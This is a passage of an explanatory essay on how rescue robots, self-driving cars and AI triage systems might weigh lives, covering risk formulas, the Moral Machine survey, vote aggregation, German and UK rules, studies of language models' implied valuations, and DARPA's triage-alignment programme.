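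The crashes that occurred in the simulation are a more independent test, and their results are less favourable. They broadly matched the pattern of risks, but the total harm to vulnerable people was about the same under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues blamed this on the small number of crashes and the inaccuracies of the risk model. The model included uncertainty about where other road users would go but not, for example, about whether the sensors had detected them. In February 2023 the Technical University of Munich, where the researchers worked, said it had validated the software only in simulation and would next test it on the road in a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

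### Creating a danger and failing to remove one

A cyclist hit by a car can complain that she would have been safe if the car had stayed in the garage. Sarah's family cannot make this complaint about the NS-4, because Sarah would have drowned if no robot had been on the bridge.

This difference explains why some parts of the formula suit cars better than rescuers. A ceiling on risk makes sense for a car because it can usually slow down or stay behind. In the river, every option leaves at least one person certain to die, which exceeds any reasonable ceiling. The extra responsibility of heavy vehicles doesn't apply to the robot either, because it did not create the danger.

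The equality principle fares worst. Suppose we count drowning as a harm of 1 and apply the formula to the two people in the water, giving average risk and equality the same weight. The worst harm is 1 under every option, so it cannot affect the choice.

| Robot's action | Spooner's risk | Sarah's risk | Average risk | Difference | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to Spooner | 0.55 | 1 | 0.775 | 0.45 | 1.225 |
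| Goes to Sarah | 1 | 0.89 | 0.945 | 0.11 | 1.055 |
| Stays on the bridge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If it considered only equality, the robot would let both Spooner and Sarah drown, because that is the only perfectly equal outcome. If a further rule forbade it to stay on the bridge, it would go to Sarah for a bad reason, which is that her rescue would probably fail and so leave the two people more nearly equal. It would go to Spooner only if equality had less than half the weight of average risk. The equality principle protects a cyclist on the road from having to bear risk for other people's convenience, but in a rescue it can make one person's improved chance of living count as a drawback.

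Separating the probability of harm from its severity does carry over, and so does using average risk, which sends the robot to Spooner, as counting expected survivors did. The ceiling is also useful when a rescuer creates a new danger. An ambulance that speeds through a town raises its patient's chance of living but puts pedestrians at risk. Its designers could let it weigh chances freely when choosing among patients, while strictly limiting the risk it imposes on pedestrians.

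### What official rules require

Governments have set several general requirements in guidance and law, but they leave manufacturers to decide most of how risk is divided. The United Nations body that harmonises vehicle regulations stated in a framework document that automated vehicles "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk", which it explained in terms of reasonably foreseeable and preventable injuries and deaths. This does not settle how to share the risks that remain.

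Germany's commission required automated driving to cause less harm overall than human drivers do. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 similarly measures safety by comparison with careful and competent human drivers, or by whether the roads become safer. Automated cars could meet either test while making some people worse off. Suppose human drivers in a region kill 70 vehicle occupants and 30 pedestrians and cyclists a year, and automated cars would kill 20 occupants and 40 pedestrians and cyclists. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 60, but ten more pedestrians and cyclists would die each year.

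Two other texts come closer to addressing how risk should be distributed. The German commission's ninth guideline distinguishes people who help create traffic risks from people who do not. In 2020 an expert group advising the European Commission issued non-binding recommendations that included giving vulnerable road users a level of protection similar to everyone else's. The group treated crash dilemmas as an extreme case of managing risk. Since 2021, German law has required manufacturers to equip autonomous vehicles with accident-avoidance systems that put human life first and aim to prevent and reduce harm. The law does not specify how much weight to give total risk, equality or the worst-off.

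Manufacturers have said little about how their cars should divide risk between people on the road. A 2014 Google patent described how a car could position itself in its lane to reduce its own exposure to risk. In 2016, a Mercedes-Benz manager told a magazine that the company's self-driving cars would put the people inside first. Mercedes-Benz's parent company, Daimler, then said that neither programmers nor machines had the right to weigh human lives. These statements are about a decade old and may not describe what either company's software does now.

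Regulators have acted before against vehicle designs that shift risk onto other people. The European Union banned bull bars, the rigid metal frames on the front of some vehicles, after studies found that they increased the danger to pedestrians and cyclists. Geisslinger and colleagues noted that software is much harder to regulate, because an inspector can't see a weight in a cost function the way they can see a steel bar. The inspector could still run the same few thousand scenarios through each company's planner and compare how much risk each planner leaves to people outside the car.

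## Whether some lives should count for more

The risk formulas for self-driving cars depend on how people are moving and how badly a collision would hurt them, not on who they are. But a camera that detects a pedestrian can also estimate her age. Asimov's roboticists gave up ranking people by their worth because it would take too long, and that reason no longer applies to a feature like age.

Suppose Ann and Ben are in equal danger, and each has a 45 per cent chance of living if the robot comes. May the robot go to Ann because she is younger, healthier, a woman or a surgeon? The expected number of survivors is 0.45 whoever it picks, so the robot cannot choose between them by counting lives.

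If a weak heart makes Ben less likely to survive the rescue, his chance should be below 45 per cent, and the robot already takes his heart into account by using that lower figure. The remaining question is whether he should lose out because his life afterwards would be shorter or less comfortable.

### Equal weight and the possible exceptions

The simplest argument for giving lives equal weight is that Ann and Ben each stand to lose the rest of their lives. A woman of 70 may want her next ten years as much as a man of 20 wants his next sixty, and neither can fairly tell the other that their life matters less.

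A committee in Seattle tried to judge people's usefulness in the early 1960s, when it decided which patients with kidney failure would get one of the few places on dialysis. Its members considered income, marriage, occupation and churchgoing, and tended to favour people like themselves. David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier complained in 1968 that the region was "no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". A machine could apply the committee's standards more consistently, but that would not improve the standards.

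The case for considering age is stronger than the case for considering the other features. One reason is the fair-innings argument. Another, which the philosopher Norman Daniels pointed out in the 1980s, is that everyone ages. If a rule favours the young, most people gain from it early in life and lose by it later, so it can treat people equally over their whole lives even though it treats a younger and an older person differently on a given day. A rule that favours women or counts against people with a lifelong disability disadvantages the same people throughout their lives.

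Rescuers are a different kind of exception. If Ann is a lifeguard who could pull two more people out once she is on the bank, going to her first may save three lives. Giving her priority for this reason doesn't imply that her life is worth more, and it makes sense only if she can help in the same emergency. New York's ventilator guidelines gave health workers no priority, partly because someone ill enough to need a ventilator would probably not be back at work before the crisis ended.

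One could also argue that we owe something to people who take risks for others. On that view, Spooner's job as a police officer counts in his favour, although it also gave him a reason to let Sarah be saved first. This seems to support a tie-break at most, since it is hard to say how many percentage points of someone else's chance of living a debt of gratitude should outweigh.

### The Moral Machine

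*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports by far the largest set of answers to such questions. Its online game, launched in June 2016 and later offered in ten languages, gathered 39.61 million decisions from more than two million people in 233 countries and territories.

Each screen showed a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. Staying on course would kill one group of one to five characters, and swerving would kill another. The player clicked the outcome they preferred. The 20 kinds of character included babies, pregnant women, executives, homeless people, criminals and dogs.

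Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was entirely random, and the other 12 included two each on species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. The program also randomised which group would die if the car did nothing, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate nine preferences separately, although there were about 26 million possible dilemmas.

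They measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. For age, the probability of sparing young characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing elderly ones. If one group must die, the two probabilities add up to 1, so players spared the young about three times in four. The three strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer and the young over the old. Players most often spared the baby, the girl, the boy and the pregnant woman. They had weaker preferences for women over men and executives over homeless people.

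The figure for age supports Sarah less than it seems to, because it compares the young with the elderly, and Spooner is not elderly. When Awad and colleagues compared single characters, the probability of being spared was only 0.15 higher for a girl than for an adult. The players also knew exactly who would die in each outcome. None of them had to choose between a child with an 11 per cent chance of survival and a man with a 45 per cent chance, so we cannot tell from the survey how many of those who favoured children would have sided with Spooner.

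The 492,921 players who filled in a questionnaire differed only slightly by age, sex, education, income, politics and religion, and none of these reversed a preference. Countries differed more. Among the 130 countries with at least 100 players, the researchers found three clusters:

- a Western cluster, with North America and much of Europe
- an Eastern cluster, which included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia
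- a Southern cluster, made up of Latin America, France and some places with French influence

The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern players also cared more than others about sparing women and fit people, and less about sparing humans over pets. In countries with greater economic inequality, players distinguished more sharply between characters of high and low status. This suggests that some of the answers reflect how a society already treats people, and that is a poor reason to program a car to follow them.

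The players were self-selected, and Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want. Bigman and Gray (2020) made a more damaging criticism in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They argued that people seemed to want unequal treatment because the trolley-style design made them prefer one group. When they gave people the option of equal treatment, most chose it.

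The two results are compatible. A person may want cars to ignore age and still choose to save the child when the only alternative is to save the old man. A manufacturer writes a general policy and can choose to ignore age, so Bigman and Gray's question is closer to the one it faces.

### Turning the answers into a vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used Moral Machine data to build a program that decides such cases. They had 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 players, whom they treated as voters. The method has four steps:

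1. Ask voters to compare pairs of outcomes.
2. From each voter's answers, learn a model that predicts their preferences in other cases.
3. Combine the individual models into one.
4. In an emergency, use the combined model to choose among the outcomes available.

They intended the last step only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and the law did not settle it.

The program describes an outcome *x* by 23 numbers, such as how many girls or executives are involved and whether they are crossing legally. A voter's model is a list of weights, β, one for each number. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results gives the outcome's score, β·*x*. The probability that the voter prefers *x* to another outcome *z* is

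Φ(β·*x* − β·*z*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference of 0 into 50 per cent and a difference of 1 into 84 per cent. To combine the voters, the program simply averages their weights. It then picks the outcome with the highest average score.

Different voting systems can elect different winners from the same ballots, but Noothigattu and colleagues proved that for this kind of model it doesn't matter which one the program uses. The outcome with the highest score would win under plurality voting, the Borda count (which awards points by rank) and several other common rules. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extended the result to other ways of defining when one outcome beats another.

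However, the theorem applies to the combined model, and averaging the voters' weights can produce a model that goes against the majority. Suppose the choice is between saving one child and saving two adults, and all three voters give each adult a weight of 1. Two voters also give the child 1, and the third gives the child 6. The child's average weight is 2.67, which is more than the adults' total of 2, so the program saves the child, although two of the three voters would probably save the adults.

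Such reversals were rare in the Moral Machine data. In 3,000 test cases, the averaged model and a Borda count on a sample of the individual models picked the same winner 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. These percentages measure only the effect of averaging. The individual models could still have been wrong about the voters, each of whom had given only about 14 answers from which to learn 23 weights. In a simulation with ten weights, 30 answers per voter produced the right winner 84.3 per cent of the time, and 100 answers did so 92.4 per cent of the time.

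Averaging can also leave a minority with less than its share of influence. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, considered a population of two groups, each with its own list of weights, which can be drawn as an arrow. The wider the angle between the arrows, the more often the groups disagree. By their formula, a minority of 30 per cent gets its way in about 26 per cent of disputes when the arrows are at right angles, but in only about 13 per cent at 150 degrees, where the groups disagree about most things.

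People might also exaggerate their views to pull the average towards them. Feffer and colleagues showed that if the majority and the minority both do this, and the process settles down, the majority wins every dispute. One remedy is to pick a voter at random each time and follow that person's preferences. The minority then prevails in proportion to its size, much as a weighted lottery gives a smaller group its share of rescues, and nobody gains by lying. But a voter with extreme views will occasionally decide who dies.

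The program could not settle the drowning case either, because its 23 numbers do not include anyone's chance of survival. A designer could not easily add one, because the votes do not show how much extra weight Sarah's survival should have. Noothigattu and colleagues noted about a similar system for allocating kidneys that if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 per cent of the time, that does not mean the young patient is worth nine times as much. They might all think the difference is very small.

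### What the German commission prohibited

The German ethics commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), is stricter about personal features than the players were. Under its ninth rule, any distinction by age, gender or "physical or mental constitution" is "strictly prohibited" in an unavoidable accident. The commission's 14 members included a former constitutional judge as chair, an auxiliary bishop and senior managers from Daimler and Volkswagen.

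| Difference between the groups | Moral Machine players | German commission |
|---|---|---|
| Humans or animals | Strongly favoured humans | Humans come first |
| More people or fewer | Strongly favoured saving more | Programming to reduce injuries may be justifiable, but one victim may not be offset against another |
| Young or old | Strongly favoured the young | No distinction allowed |
| Women or men | Favoured women, less strongly | No distinction allowed |
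| High or low social status | Favoured high status, less strongly | No distinction allowed |

The entry on numbers follows from the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving's distinction between known victims and those whom nobody can yet identify, though it looks contradictory. The commission thought that programming to keep the number of victims low could be justified if it lowers everybody's risk equally, because it would then be in the interest even of the person who later dies. It compared this to vaccination, which harms a few people to protect everyone.

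The condition about equal risk is hard to meet. Suppose a program halves the yearly risk to drivers and cuts the risk to cyclists by a quarter. Everyone is safer, but not equally, so on a strict reading the argument no longer holds. If equal benefit is not required, a rule that favours children would seem to pass too, since nearly everyone would have benefited from it as a child.

Rescue conflicts are among the cases that the commission did not resolve. It thought that when several lives are already in imminent danger, and all that matters is saving as many innocent people as possible, it might be reasonable to choose the course in which the fewest people die. Its members could not agree on this and recommended further study. A robot on the riverbank faces this kind of case, because Ann and Ben are both drowning before it acts.

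The ban also leaves open whether a machine may use a personal feature as evidence of someone's chances of survival. Suppose a car must hit one of two pedestrians, and the collision would have a 60 per cent chance of killing the 80-year-old but a 20 per cent chance of killing the 30-year-old. A car that minimises expected deaths will steer towards the younger pedestrian. Age then decides who gets hit, even though the program doesn't value either life more. If the rule forbids this, more people will die. If the rule allows it, "physical constitution" can still determine the outcome, and an inspector has to look inside the program to tell whether it estimated each person's chances or judged their worth.

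According to Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, the federal government adopted an action plan in August 2017 to implement the commission's rules. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous vehicles barred accident-avoidance systems from weighing human lives by personal characteristics.

### Whether a popular answer is a good one

Awad and colleagues said that a government refusing to give children special status would have to explain why, and would face a strong backlash when a car killed a child. They did not say that governments must follow the players' preferences. The German rule therefore raises the question, for anyone who favours voting, of how much weight a large majority should have if it prefers something wrong.

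In the paper that recounts the death of Elaine Herzberg, LaCroix criticised using dilemmas as benchmarks, which are sets of test questions used to score systems. A program scores well if it agrees with the Moral Machine's players, and researchers then describe it as more ethical. But the score measures how closely the program matches average opinion, which LaCroix considers worth very little as evidence about ethics.

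He called this a category mistake. Philosophers design dilemmas to have no agreed answer, and use them to find out why our judgments change when a detail changes. Foot invented her trolley case for this purpose, not to learn what to do about trolleys. It is therefore a mistake to treat the most popular response to a dilemma as the correct one.

LaCroix considered the reply that there are no moral facts, in which case public acceptance is the best thing to measure. He accepted that survey data would then be the right tool. But he objected that people who use it seldom say they are measuring acceptance, and that companies have an obvious interest in selling a car as "ethical".

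The democratic reply does not depend on whether moral facts exist. Philosophers have disagreed about these cases for decades, the cars need some rule, and the people a rule may kill have a claim to help choose it. Awad and colleagues added that even a rule endorsed by every ethicist would achieve nothing if the public refused to buy the cars or tolerate them on the roads. Noothigattu and colleagues quoted an earlier suggestion that when many people's views are combined, their individual moral mistakes are "washed out in the aggregate".

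Averaging cancels out mistakes only when they point in different directions. If most people in a country undervalue the homeless, the average will preserve the error and make it look official. The argument from participation is better, but it requires more than a poll. Voters in a democracy can hear from the people a law would harm, and courts can strike the law down. The Moral Machine's players didn't hear from anyone their choices would harm, and many were presumably playing a game. A parliament that debated the matter and gave children priority could still be mistaken, but it would have a much stronger claim to obedience than an average of players' answers.

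### Language models that choose between lives

The makers of language models do not normally program in a weight for each kind of person, but researchers can estimate such weights from a model's choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) made models choose between many pairs of outcomes, such as saving some number of people from one country or a different number from another. They then fitted scores to the choices, much as Noothigattu and colleagues had done with voters' choices. They calculated that GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

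An exchange rate like this can be large even if the underlying preference is mild. Mazeika and colleagues assumed that the score for saving *N* people has the form *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *a* shows how much the model responds to numbers and *b* depends on the country. Suppose a model picks one Japanese person over one American 72 per cent of the time, which under Noothigattu and colleagues' formula is a gap of about 0.58 in score. The number of Americans needed to close the gap is

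*N* = e^(0.58 ÷ *a*)

The answer is about 1.8 if *a* is 1 and about 10 if *a* is 0.25. Both models have exactly the same preference between two individuals, but the second is less sensitive to the number of people. That is a serious fault in a rescuer, though a different one from placing very little value on American lives.

The rates also depend on which answers the model is allowed to give. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, repeated a comparison of this kind but let the model say it had no preference, which it mostly did. Bigman and Gray made much the same criticism of the Moral Machine. In both the original comparison and the Moral Machine, a forced choice turned what may have been indifference, or a belief in equality, into a ranking of lives.

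In *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2025), Jin and colleagues translated Moral Machine dilemmas into more than 100 languages and put them to 19 models. They compared the models' preferences on species, sex, fitness, status, age and number with those of players in the countries where people speak each language. Agreement varied considerably between languages. The standard was again average opinion, so LaCroix's objection applies, and a model that ignored social status would score lower wherever the players had considered it. But a rescue service would still have good reason to worry if a model changed the order of rescue when the caller switched from English to Urdu.

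In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) tested versions of GPT-4, Claude and Llama and a sample of Americans for omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting more severely than equal or greater harm from doing nothing. In dilemmas where someone could prevent a greater harm by causing a lesser one, the models advised inaction more often than the people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the question was whether to refrain from acting instead of whether to act.

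Such a model would not necessarily let both Ann and Ben drown, because omission bias concerns harmful actions and swimming to Ann harms nobody. The model's tendency to answer "no" is more worrying, because a robot that asked it "Should I leave Ben?" and then "Should I leave Ann?" might get "no" both times.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), by Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, comes closest to the subject of robots in fiction. They had a language model recall key decisions by robots and AI systems in 824 films, series and books, and write 9,056 questions about similar situations. They then compared the fictional decisions and a current model's answers with what human voters found acceptable. The fictional decisions agreed with the voters 21.2 per cent of the time, and the model's answers 79.4 per cent. Giving the model written principles that the researchers had generated from the same stories raised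 its agreement to 95.8 per cent.

Many fictional robots behave appallingly, so doing better than they do is a low standard. The questions also depend on a model's memory of the plots, and a high overall score does not show how a model would treat two people with equal claims. All of these tests recorded what models from 2025 or earlier wrote about imaginary cases.

### Triage software that copies a decision-maker

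A hospital or an army that wants such a system to make consistent choices has to specify what it should value. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) describes a way to separate values from facts. The researchers asked a model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate conversation, for a decision. In some versions they stated how much worse it was to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily.

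If missing an emergency is *c* times as bad as an unnecessary trip to hospital, the patient should go when the probability of an emergency is above 1 ÷ (1 + *c*). That is 20 per cent if *c* is 4, and 5 per cent if *c* is 19. When the probability and *c* are both stated, a doctor can see whether a bad decision came from a wrong estimate or from a value she rejects. Spooner's complaint about the NS-4 concerned its values rather than its estimates.

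Other researchers use written instructions to tell a model which values to apply. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) introduced a set of medical triage scenarios with answers that reflect different attributes of a decision-maker, including fairness, aversion to risk, utilitarianism and "moral desert" (how far a patient's conduct should affect their treatment). In one scenario, six wounded soldiers arrive at a field hospital, and the medic can treat only three herself and must leave the rest to an inexperienced assistant. The researchers instructed small models from the Falcon, Mistral and Llama 2 families to be high or low in an attribute, and checked whether their choices matched. *DecisionFlow* (2025) used similar instructions, but first had a model extract the patients and treatment conditions from the description.

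*ALIGN* (2025), which describes software for comparing such settings, gives an example in which a thief and a person who tried to stop him are both hurt, the thief more seriously. Without special instructions, the model treated the thief first because of his injuries. When set to high moral desert, it treated the other person first, on the ground that he had more "moral merit". The instruction overrode a difference in medical need. Ordinary triage does not allow this, partly because a medic who has just arrived may be wrong about who the thief is.

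Much of the interest in such settings comes from In the Moment, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA. Turek (2024) described its aim as building battlefield triage software that shares the decision-making attributes of trusted people. The programme defines trust as a person's willingness to hand over a difficult decision. It also tries to score how closely a system matches a person.

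DARPA (2022) planned to test this by showing medical professionals decisions made by an aligned program, a baseline program and a human expert. Without knowing which was which, the professionals would say to whom they would delegate. The first phase would cover small military units with few resources, and the second would cover disasters with many casualties (DARPA, *In the Moment teams begin work to understand how humans can develop*, 2023).

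Kitware, one of the contractors, reports in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* that its first-phase software matched human decision-makers on several attributes, outperformed baseline models and earned higher ratings for trust. This is the company's account of its own work, though it has released the software for others to examine. The second phase began in April 2025 and, according to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), extends the work to cybersecurity. In October 2025, British military medics at Colchester and Brize Norton took part in trials of whether people delegate more readily to a person or machine that shares their priorities.

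Even if they do, the result will be about the person who delegates. A medic who thinks thieves should wait may well trust a program that makes them wait, but the wounded thief has no say in which medic the program copies. Human medics already differ in this way, but each treats only the patients in front of them. If an army copied one medic's values into every unit, that medic's view of what patients deserve would affect thousands of people. An army could avoid the worst of this by fixing some values for everyone, such as treating patients by medical need whatever they have done. Medics could then adjust only the settings on which reasonable triage rules differ, such as how much risk to accept.
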